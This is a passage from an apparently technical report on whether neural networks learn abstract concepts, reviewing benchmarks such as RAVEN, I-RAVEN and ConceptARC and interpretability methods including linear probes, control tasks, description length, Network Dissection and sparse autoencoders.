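RAVEN, another large set of matrix puzzles, had a more serious form of this flaw. Each wrong option was made by changing a single attribute of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is a large black square. The left-hand column below shows four options made this way.

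| Options made as in RAVEN | Options made as in I-RAVEN |
|---|---|
| Large black square | Large black square |
| Large black circle | Large black circle |
| Large white square | Large white square |
| Small black square | Large white circle |

In the left-hand column, three of the four options are large, three are black and three are square. Only the correct answer is large, black and square, so a network can find it by majority vote on each attribute, without the question.

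I-RAVEN, a corrected version of RAVEN, keeps the questions and replaces the wrong options. It starts from the correct answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed, here the shape. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, here the colour, which gives the four options on the right (a third round would give eight). Half of the four are black and half are square, so the majority vote no longer favours any of them.

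Better answer options remove only this shortcut, and a network might still find others in the grids. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) describe earlier tests in which they gave many variations on a single concept to programs that had scored higher than people on RAVEN. The results suggested that the programs had not learned concepts that generalise.

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, reduced the puzzle to one sample row of three panels and two other rows, one of which follows the same rule as the sample. Either row can be correct, depending on the sample. The network chose the row whose representation was closer to the sample's. They used 40 rules, such as "constant shape", and left five out of each network's training.

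The Scattering Compositional Learner, the best of four designs, was wrong on 26.8 per cent of the trials that Shang and colleagues also gave to 25 people. The people were wrong on 27.0 per cent. The network also tended to make more errors on the pairs of rules that took people longer, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 13 pairs. But the network had trained on a very large number of rows, while the people had no training on the rules. The five rules missing from training were also new only as combinations. For example, a network that was not trained on "constant shape" could have been trained on "constant number" and on other rules about shape.

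### Same and different

Young infants and honeybees can learn to tell pairs of identical objects from pairs of different ones, but for years neural networks seemed unable to. The usual test images showed two randomly generated closed curves. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that convolutional networks trained from scratch tended to memorise the training examples and fail on new curves. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, which did no better than chance on new curves.

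They then tried pretrained networks and more varied objects. They made four sets of images, one each of squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each image showed two objects, either identical down to the pixel or different, on a white background. They fine-tuned each network on 6,400 images from one set and tested it on new objects from all four. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs for a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP.

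| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The transformer fine-tuned on squiggles was nearly perfect on every test set, although one of its five runs did much worse. The one fine-tuned on photographs was perfect on new photographs but scored at chance on squiggles. A model can therefore use a shortcut even on a relational task, because two different objects in photographs usually differ in colour and texture as well as shape.

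To find out which features each network used to judge sameness, Tartaglini and colleagues made pairs of objects that matched in only some respects. A CLIP transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes classified two objects as "same" 89 per cent of the time if they had the same colour and texture but different shapes. When the training shapes were plain grey, that figure fell to 2 per cent. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, which may be why they were the best training material.

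A network could also pass these tests by looking for identical patches of pixels. To check for this, Tartaglini and colleagues used realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, seen from different angles and in different light, so that no two objects matched pixel for pixel. CLIP transformers scored 80 to 90 per cent without any training on such images, so matching pixels can't explain all of their success. The other networks did not consistently do as well.

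The transformers may already have learned the relation from CLIP's training data, since its captions can contain phrases such as "two of" or "the same". Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations could tell "same" from "different" with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the objects. The experiment therefore shows that a standard network can have a general relation of sameness, but not that it can learn one from 6,400 pairs of squiggles. The section on what networks use describes later work by several members of the team on how such transformers compare the two objects internally.

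### Puzzles grouped by concept

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, avoids the problem of flawed answer options because it isn't multiple choice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

A solver can produce a correct grid without understanding the concept, because another rule might give the same grid. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore created ConceptARC, which has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts and three test grids for each puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the rule is to keep only the objects with the same shape, and in another it is to keep only the lines with the same orientation. In a third, the solver compares the two halves of a grid and copies both if they match, but only the left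 half if they don't. A shortcut that works for one of these puzzles is unlikely to work for the others.

In 2023, people solved between 83 and 97 per cent of the test grids for each concept, with three attempts at each grid. The program that had won a 2020 ARC competition solved between 23 and 77 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 solved between 3 and 33 per cent. Within two years, OpenAI's o3 had matched people's accuracy.

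### Scoring the rule apart from the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to produce the grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups: correct and intended by the puzzle's designers, correct for the examples but unintended, and incorrect. On a subset of the rules, pairs of raters agreed 85 per cent of the time.

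The models usually received each grid as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, but the models sometimes used their numerical order. In one puzzle, the correct output is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2 5 8. If the middle colour were coded as 9 instead, the row would be 2 9 8, and the intended rule would give 9 but Claude's would give 8.

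The table shows how often each model produced the correct grid from text and what share of those correct grids came with each kind of rule. The models had one attempt and could run Python code. The shares for people exclude rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
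| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the figure was 9 per cent, or 7 per cent if the total includes unclassified rules. On grid accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people.

When the models saw the grids as images, the share of correct grids instead understated how often they found the intended rule. For o3, 29.2 per cent of the grids were correct, but 40.0 per cent of the rules were the intended ones. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models had trouble recognising the size of the grid, among other things, so they could understand a rule and still fail to carry it out. On the puzzles about same and different, o3 solved 83 per cent as text and 27 per cent as images,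 while people solved 68 per cent.

A model may state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid followed its stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, so the stated rules are reasonable evidence of the rules the models used. However, the stated rules were not very stable. When each model solved 48 test grids three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because people saw only images and nobody has tested whether they would use the digits too.

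In a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's accuracy on the public ARC evaluation set fell from 77 and 81 per cent in two runs to 63 and 67 per cent. They suggest that the model has overfitted to the digits, though the symbols may instead be harder to read as a grid. The model kept about four fifths of its accuracy, so it solved most of these puzzles without depending on the order of the digits.

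### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the 400 public ARC training puzzles and set five further tasks for each:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
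- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 led Kimi K2.5 by 24 percentage points at solving the puzzles in the ordinary way, but both models passed all five further tasks on about 38 per cent.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. To separate this effect from a real weakness, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2 per cent of trials that repeated a single kind of task five times. Varying the tasks therefore revealed some extra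 failures, but repetition alone would have revealed most of them. Each task also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again every time. A failure could mean that it inferred the wrong rule on that occasion, not that it could not use the right one.

Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its answer there agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time. The low figure is partly to be expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Still, it shows that in most of these failures the model was not consistently applying a slightly different rule.

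The models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time on 50 new puzzles that the team wrote. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the public puzzles, because the new puzzles were probably harder and at least some of the models had trained on the public ones. Most of the models also had little time for reasoning, and newer models have appeared since.

### Testing the same rule on ten grids

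ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that creates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. For example, it can draw a hollow rectangle among some markers, select the objects inside the rectangle and recolour them green. They made 100 puzzles for each concept, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked all of them by hand.

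The models tested all had publicly available weights and received the grids as text. These are the scores of the best two models on some of the concepts.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Inside and outside | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Order | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 44.1% |
| Count | 33.3% | 27.5% |
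| All 16 concepts | 63.5% | 58.0% |

The models did well on puzzles about the position of objects and worse on those about comparing or counting them. The low counting scores may partly reflect the puzzles' less common format, which shows the count as coloured stripes laid over the original grid.

Qwen scored 63.5 per cent overall. It solved all ten grids for 23.2 per cent of the puzzles, none for about 7 per cent, and only some for the other 70 per cent. If it had understood each rule either completely or not at all, the same score would have meant solving all ten grids for 63.5 per cent of the puzzles and none for the rest. In the partly solved puzzles, it may have inferred a rule that only partly matched the intended one, or made mistakes in applying the right one.

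Three examples may also be too few for some networks. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small vision transformer from scratch on the examples from all 1,600 puzzles, and it solved all ten test grids for only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, it solved all ten for 58.3 per cent.

They also looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. They recorded Qwen's activations after it had read the three examples and averaged them over eight different sets of examples to get one vector per puzzle. Then they measured how often the vectors for two puzzles with the same label were closer together than the vectors for two with different labels. For example, a recolouring puzzle should be closer to another recolouring puzzle than to one about moving objects. If the vectors had nothing to do with the labels, this would happen 50 per cent of the time.

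In the early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, closeness depended most on the operation. In the layer where this effect was strongest, the score was 73.4 per cent for the operation, 64.5 for the concept, 62.5 for the layout and 57.7 for the way of selecting objects. Among puzzles that looked alike, the score for the operation was still 71.6 per cent. The small vision transformer had a similar pattern, with 86.2 per cent for the operation and 70.8 for the concept.

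The models therefore seem to represent an operation, such as moving, similarly across puzzles that otherwise differ, which fits this report's definition of an abstraction. These abstractions may not be the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind. The distinction is not sharp, though, because half of the benchmark's 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", are themselves operations. Mondorf and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and does not establish whether the models rely on these representations to solve the puzzles.

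### Learning a word's grammar from pictures

In English, a singular noun takes "jumps" and a plural noun takes "jump". A language model could learn this as a general rule or as a long list of words that often appear together. To distinguish between the two, Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught a pair of new nouns to models that accept both text and images. Only the images showed which noun was plural.

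Studdiford and Misra added two new words, here called "wug" and "wugs", to two Qwen3-VL models. A model receives each word as a vector of numbers, and the vectors for the new words started as random noise around the average of some real nouns. The models did not receive the spelling, so they could not use the final "s". The training images showed either one imaginary creature or two, with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", which differed only in the new word. Studdiford and Misra trained only the two new vectors and froze the rest of each model.

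The test used text alone. The model had to give a higher probability to "The tiny wug jumps" than to "The tiny wug jump", and the reverse for "wugs". Harder sentences had up to three nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The smaller model, with 2 billion weights, averaged 74.4 per cent over 50 training runs. It scored 67.4 per cent with a different creature and 69.5 per cent with plain pink blobs. Both models did better on real nouns, but they stayed above chance on the new ones even with three nouns in between.

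During training, the vector for "wug" moved towards those of real singular nouns and the vector for "wugs" towards those of real plurals. Studdiford and Misra also tried several ways of changing a model's activations to make it switch between singular and plural verbs. They developed these changes on real nouns before adding the new words, but the changes generally worked on the new words too. The changes worked about equally well whether a model had learned the words from images or from sentences that indicated their grammatical number.

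Word lists can't explain this result, because the captions never used the new words as the subject of a verb. The models probably already linked pictures of several animals with plural nouns, and training added "wugs" to those nouns. They applied an agreement rule they already had to a word whose grammatical number they had learned only from pictures. The study covers a single rule of English and two small models from one family.

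## Reading a chosen concept from a layer with a probe

A model's answers to questions about relations and rules give only indirect evidence about its activations. To look for a concept in the activations directly, researchers most often train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from one layer's activations. They collect images labeled for a concept, such as shape, run them through the network with its weights frozen, and train the classifier on the layer's activations. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on images left out of its training.

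For an activation vector h, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

The probe multiplies h by the weights W and adds the constants b to get a score for each label, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method to computer vision and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained probes on the blocks of a ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where guessing gives an error of 99.9 per cent.

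| Position in the network | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| Block 1 | 94% |
| Block 7 | 76% |
| Block 13 | 51% |
| Block 16 (last) | 31% |

The probe error fell at almost every block. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, found a similar pattern in newer networks. In a 12-layer vision transformer, probe accuracy rose from 2 per cent after the first layer to 84 per cent after the last.

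A linear classifier can extract information about the image more easily from deeper layers, although these layers don't contain more of it, because each layer computes its activations only from earlier ones. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but someone who had to escape the lion could use only the photograph.

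The probes in these experiments predicted the same classes the networks were trained to predict. The falling error therefore shows that the networks compute their answers gradually, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on abstractions. In a network that labels coloured shapes by colour, a probe for "square" could improve with depth if most squares are red.

### What a probe can learn by itself

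A probe can score well by learning the concept on its own, with little help from the network. For example, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch as a probe on raw pixels would reach its usual ImageNet accuracy of about 76 per cent, which would show only that a ResNet can learn to classify photographs. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can recover anything computable from the input. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the concept unless it is compared with a baseline.

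Linear probes are weaker than nonlinear ones, but they can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. A linear probe that reads 2,048 activations can usually fit any labels on 1,000 training images, and early layers of image networks can have millions of activations. Alain and Bengio reduced the number of activations by averaging them over positions in the image or keeping a random subset.

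In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun or verb. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every training and test sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

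Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For a linear probe, this difference was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. The table compares the linear probe with probes whose hidden layer lets them learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
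| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task may come from a greater ability to memorise. It also often mistagged singular names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining separate clues about plurals and names, which the linear probe was less able to do.

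Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a concept best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a good guide to its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as too unlike real language. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe,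 but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A probe can look up a word's tag only if it can identify the word from the layer, so the control score partly depends on the layer.

These objections make the exact size of a selectivity score hard to interpret. A low score is still a useful warning, because a probe that learns arbitrary labels with 93 per cent accuracy could have learned many of the real ones in the same way.

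### Shuffled labels and fixed arbitrary labels

Researchers often confuse control tasks with the simpler check of shuffling the training labels. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", which could mean either. Suppose a dataset has 50 photographs of each of 100 objects, some for training and some for testing, and the concept is whether the object is round.

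| | Training labels | Test labels | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | True labels, shuffled among the photographs | True labels | The true labels have leaked to the probe |
| Control task | One random label for each object | The same random label for each object | The probe can memorise objects |

A probe trained on shuffled labels can't learn anything that helps it predict the true labels, so even a very powerful one should score at chance unless the true labels reach it some other way, such as through a programming error. But in a control task, a powerful probe can score highly because the label it learns for an object is also correct for that object's test photographs.

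Krishna Kumar shuffled the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The probes' accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.20 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Krishna Kumar concludes that the probes do not exploit spurious correlations, but the check can't show this. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the image, including any spurious cues, so a probe that relied entirely on the background would also have fallen to chance accuracy.

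*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a control task in which each distinct word gets one random part of speech, and these labels replace the original ones in the training, validation and test sets.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used fixed arbitrary labels to check probes on six language models. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,024 units and covered 12 tasks, such as naming an object's colour or a word's first letter. An answer counted as correct if the right word was among the probe's ten highest-scoring words. For each control probe, Nadaf gave every input a random label from the same task and kept that label across all eight wordings of the question.

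| Task and model | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Llama | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Colour, Mistral Instruct | 88% | 99% | −10 |
| First letter, Llama | 33% | 31% | +2 |
| First letter, Gemma Instruct | 91% | 35% | +57 |
| Category of a thing, Gemma Instruct | 94% | 17% | +77 |

On the colour task, the probes scored between 82 and 88 per cent on all six models, which would have looked like six findings without the control. But the control probes scored higher on every model, between 88 and 99 per cent, so Nadaf rejected all six results. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe with ten guesses can list them all regardless of the object.

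Nadaf tested the control probes only on objects left out of their training, so they could not have succeeded by memorising objects. The control exposed a flaw in the scoring. The control probes did better than the real ones, but this probably means little, because only a fifth of the 85 objects were set aside for testing and each gap amounts to one or two objects.

The results also don't show that the models fail to encode colour, because a probe that read every colour correctly could hardly have scored higher than one that simply listed all the colours. Counting only the top answer would have been a fairer test.

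The right control depends on the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position, so that only position helps the probe. Probes given the true labels did better than probes given the shuffled ones in all 50 cases.

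### Measuring how much a probe has to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even when one needs far more data or a much more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations.

Suppose Alice has the activations and labels for 1,000 images of squares and circles, and Bob has only the activations. Without a probe, Alice has to send one bit per label, or 1,000 bits. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. That is 0.07 bits when p is 0.95 and a full bit when p is 0.5. But Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

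In the online code, Alice does this by sending the labels in batches. She sends the first batch without a probe, and both of them train identical probes on it. She uses the probe to compress the next batch, and then both retrain on everything sent so far. With t₁ labels in the first batch and K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

The sum covers all the later labels, and each p comes from a probe trained only on earlier batches. The table compares a concept that is easy to read from the activations with one that is hard to read.

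| Batch | Easy concept | Hard concept |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 400 labels | 30 bits (p = 0.95) | 295 bits (p = 0.60) |
| Last 500 labels | 7 bits (p = 0.99) | 7 bits (p = 0.99) |
| Total | 137 bits | 402 bits |

Both probes end up equally good, but encoding the labels for the hard concept takes almost three times as many bits because its probe learned more slowly. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the compressed labels. The code length for the weights is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, and simpler probes take fewer bits to send.

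On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5 per cent accurate for parts of speech and 91.9 per cent accurate for the control task. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control task's arbitrary tags. On the word vectors that ELMo's first layer receives, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on the real one (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), so selectivity was negative, but the real tags still had the shorter description (173 kilobits against 302). Description length also changed little across ten probe sizes, so researchers don't have to tune the probe to see the difference between the two tasks.

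### Untrained networks, raw pixels and surface cues

Another baseline runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are still random. This shows how much of the score comes from the input and the network's design. Alain and Bengio tried it on handwritten digits and found that passing the images through random layers cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. Random layers combine pixels in many ways, some of which happen to help a linear classifier. A score of 98 per cent on a trained network would therefore not show that it had learned anything about digits from training.

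A probe on raw pixels shows how hard the task is without any network. Its error on the digits was 8 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement. On ImageNet its error was 99 per cent, so the 31 per cent error at the end of the ResNet-50 is a large improvement. Showing how much of that improvement comes from training would still require probing an untrained ResNet-50.

Accuracy can also make a trained network look no better than an untrained one. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on that network and 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

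Neither these baselines nor description length detects a shortcut in the probe's own dataset. In the coloured-shapes example, a probe can score 95 per cent on shape by reading colour. To check for this, researchers can train the best classifier they can on surface cues alone, without using the network, and credit the probe only with its accuracy beyond that classifier's.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires this baseline for probes meant to detect whether a language model was trained on a particular set of texts. In one widely used collection, the texts the model had seen were older than the unseen ones, so they also differed in topic and style. Earlier researchers could tell the two groups apart without using the model. A probe scored 69.8 on this collection, where guessing would score 50. On texts from a single dataset with no difference in date, the same method scored only 54.0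 and 51.9.

Subtracting a baseline adds uncertainty, because the baseline is itself an estimate. Braun's only statistically significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong in fewer than one in 100 cases. When Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

With generated images, researchers can avoid the problem by including every combination of colour and shape equally often. They can also test the probe in a context that was not in its training data, as a later section describes.

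### Following a concept through a vision-language model

Probes can help locate where a model loses information. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection converts them into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. Chandhok and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of each stage and compared the probes' predictions with the written answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion weights.

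| Task | Probe on vision encoder | Probe on projection | Probe on language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The encoder and projection clearly distinguished the dog breeds, but the model usually named the wrong one. Chandhok and colleagues blame such failures on the language model and the way it was trained to work with the vision encoder, whereas earlier researchers had blamed the encoder itself. Only 0.17 per cent of the examples in that training were about dog breeds. In the related model LLaVA-NEXT, enlarging the language model from 7 to 34 billion weights raised the accuracy of written answers about breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 per cent.

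Comparing a probe with a written answer is not entirely fair, because the probe was trained on labelled dogs for this exact task. But the probe on the language model's output had the same training and scored only 25.9 per cent, so the probe's training doesn't explain the whole gap. Chandhok and colleagues also ran a control task with shuffled labels. They did not report a baseline from an untrained encoder alongside these scores, so the probes show where breed is easy to read but not how much of that is due to the encoder's training.

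The spatial task had the opposite pattern. A larger version of LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion weights, answered 74.0 per cent of the questions correctly, while the probe on its vision encoder scored only 50.5 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and a language model without the image scored 25.6 per cent, so the questions alone did not reveal the answers. LLaVA's language model receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained much more spatial information than the probe could read. Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that the encoder loses spatial information. The probe probably scored low because they averaged the encoder's vectors over the whole image before training the probe, which discards much of the information about where things are.

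### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain amount of data, could not read the concept from the chosen activations. The activations may still encode the concept in another form.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is labelled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. Working out colour from ownership and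 turn therefore has the same structure as judging whether two shapes are the same, and can't be done by adding up separate evidence from each.

Some concepts are not arranged along a straight line. Lee and colleagues cite language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division in a number system that wraps around after 97, as a clock does after 12. The nonlinear last part of the network gave the right answer about 95 per cent of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20 per cent of the time. The activations contained the answer, but the linear probe usually failed to recover it.

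A more flexible probe can find some of what a linear readout misses, as long as the control score stays low. Nadaf looked for capital city names in a Llama model's activations. The model's output layer, applied directly to earlier activations, ranked the right word in its top ten in at most 5.6 per cent of cases. A probe with a hidden layer reached 39.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for its control.

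In five other combinations of task and model, neither method found the answer, even though adding a vector to the activations could make the model produce it. Nadaf takes these as cases that no available readout can decode, but three of the five are colour tasks, where the flawed scoring would have missed any success by the probe.

A linear probe's failure is more informative in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, because the network's output layer is also linear. If no linear probe can read shape there, even with plenty of data, the output layer can't separate squares from circles either. In earlier layers, the evidence that a concept is absent is stronger if more flexible probes also fail and if the same procedure finds the concept in another network known to encode it. A successful probe shows that a network encodes a concept, but not that the network uses it.

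## Listing the concepts a network encodes without choosing them first

A probe can detect only the concept it was trained on, so a network could encode hundreds of others without anyone noticing. Other methods aim to list the concepts a network encodes. Network Dissection matches individual units to labelled parts of images, sparse autoencoders search a layer for directions that represent concepts, and interaction methods look for groups of image regions that affect the output together.

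### Matching units to labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, examined the units of convolutional networks one at a time. Each unit is one filter, and its activations across the image form a map of where it responds. The researchers compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with over 1,000 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The procedure for each unit is as follows:

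- Run all the images through the network and find the level that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed.
- Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above that level.
- For each label, count the pixels that are in both the marked and the labelled area, and divide by the pixels that are in either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
- Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

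Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both. The IoU for "lamp" is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass it if they share 8 per cent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of units with a label but not the ranking of the networks. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that at least one of its units detects.

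Early layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, and the last convolutional layer had more for objects and their parts. A network trained to colour in greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors. To check the automatic labels, people looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. For those in the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent.

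Bau and colleagues then tested whether concepts line up with individual units better than with random mixtures of units. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each of its 256 units became a random mixture of the original ones. The number of concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and produce the same outputs. A linear probe would also do equally well before and after. The count therefore measures how well concepts line up with single units, not how many concepts the layer encodes.

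Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Adding normalisation layers greatly reduced the number of detectors, but accuracy only changed from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. In a version of AlexNet with a simpler output stage, tripling the width of the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors and slightly lower accuracy. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a concept.

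A high count doesn't prove abstraction either. A unit that responds to fur will activate on many cats, so it may be labeled "cat" even though it detects a texture. The inventory is also limited to Broden's labels, so the researchers have still chosen the concepts in advance, though the list is much longer.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts need not line up with units, listing them requires searching for other directions in the layer. A layer may also encode more concepts than it has units, an idea known as superposition. This is possible if each input contains only a few concepts, because their directions can then overlap without much confusion.

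A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on another network's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

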